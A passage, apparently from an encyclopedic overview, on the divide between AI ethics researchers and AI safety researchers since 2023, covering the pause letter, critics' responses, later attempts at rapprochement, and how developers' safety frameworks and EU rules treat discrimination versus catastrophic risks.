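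Relations got worse in 2023, after the open letter calling for a pause and a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sætra and Danaher (2023) listed some of the ethics researchers who attacked these texts, including Gebru, Meredith Whittaker of AI Now and Deborah Raji, who had repeated the "Gender Shades" audit. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), written by AI100's founder and leaders, described a "growing divide". It made ten recommendations, including research on fairness and on catastrophic outcomes, but did not specify how much of each.

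The two groups have since moved somewhat closer. A new professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, has both subjects in its name, but Roytburg and Miller noticed that its call for papers still put them in separate tracks. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how safety researchers responded to criticism by taking up governance and the wider systems in which people use AI.

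The line between present harms and existential risk is still clear in leading developers' safety frameworks, which set out when they will restrict a model. Silva and Oduro found that these frameworks concentrate on biological and other weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, and that most do not treat racial discrimination as a reason to restrict a model. The chip-maker Nvidia and the Canadian company Cohere were exceptions. In Europe, the Commission can already enforce the rules for general-purpose models, but the rules for hiring software have been delayed. The official reasons for the delay did not concern extinction, though a critic might see it as confirming the distraction argument.
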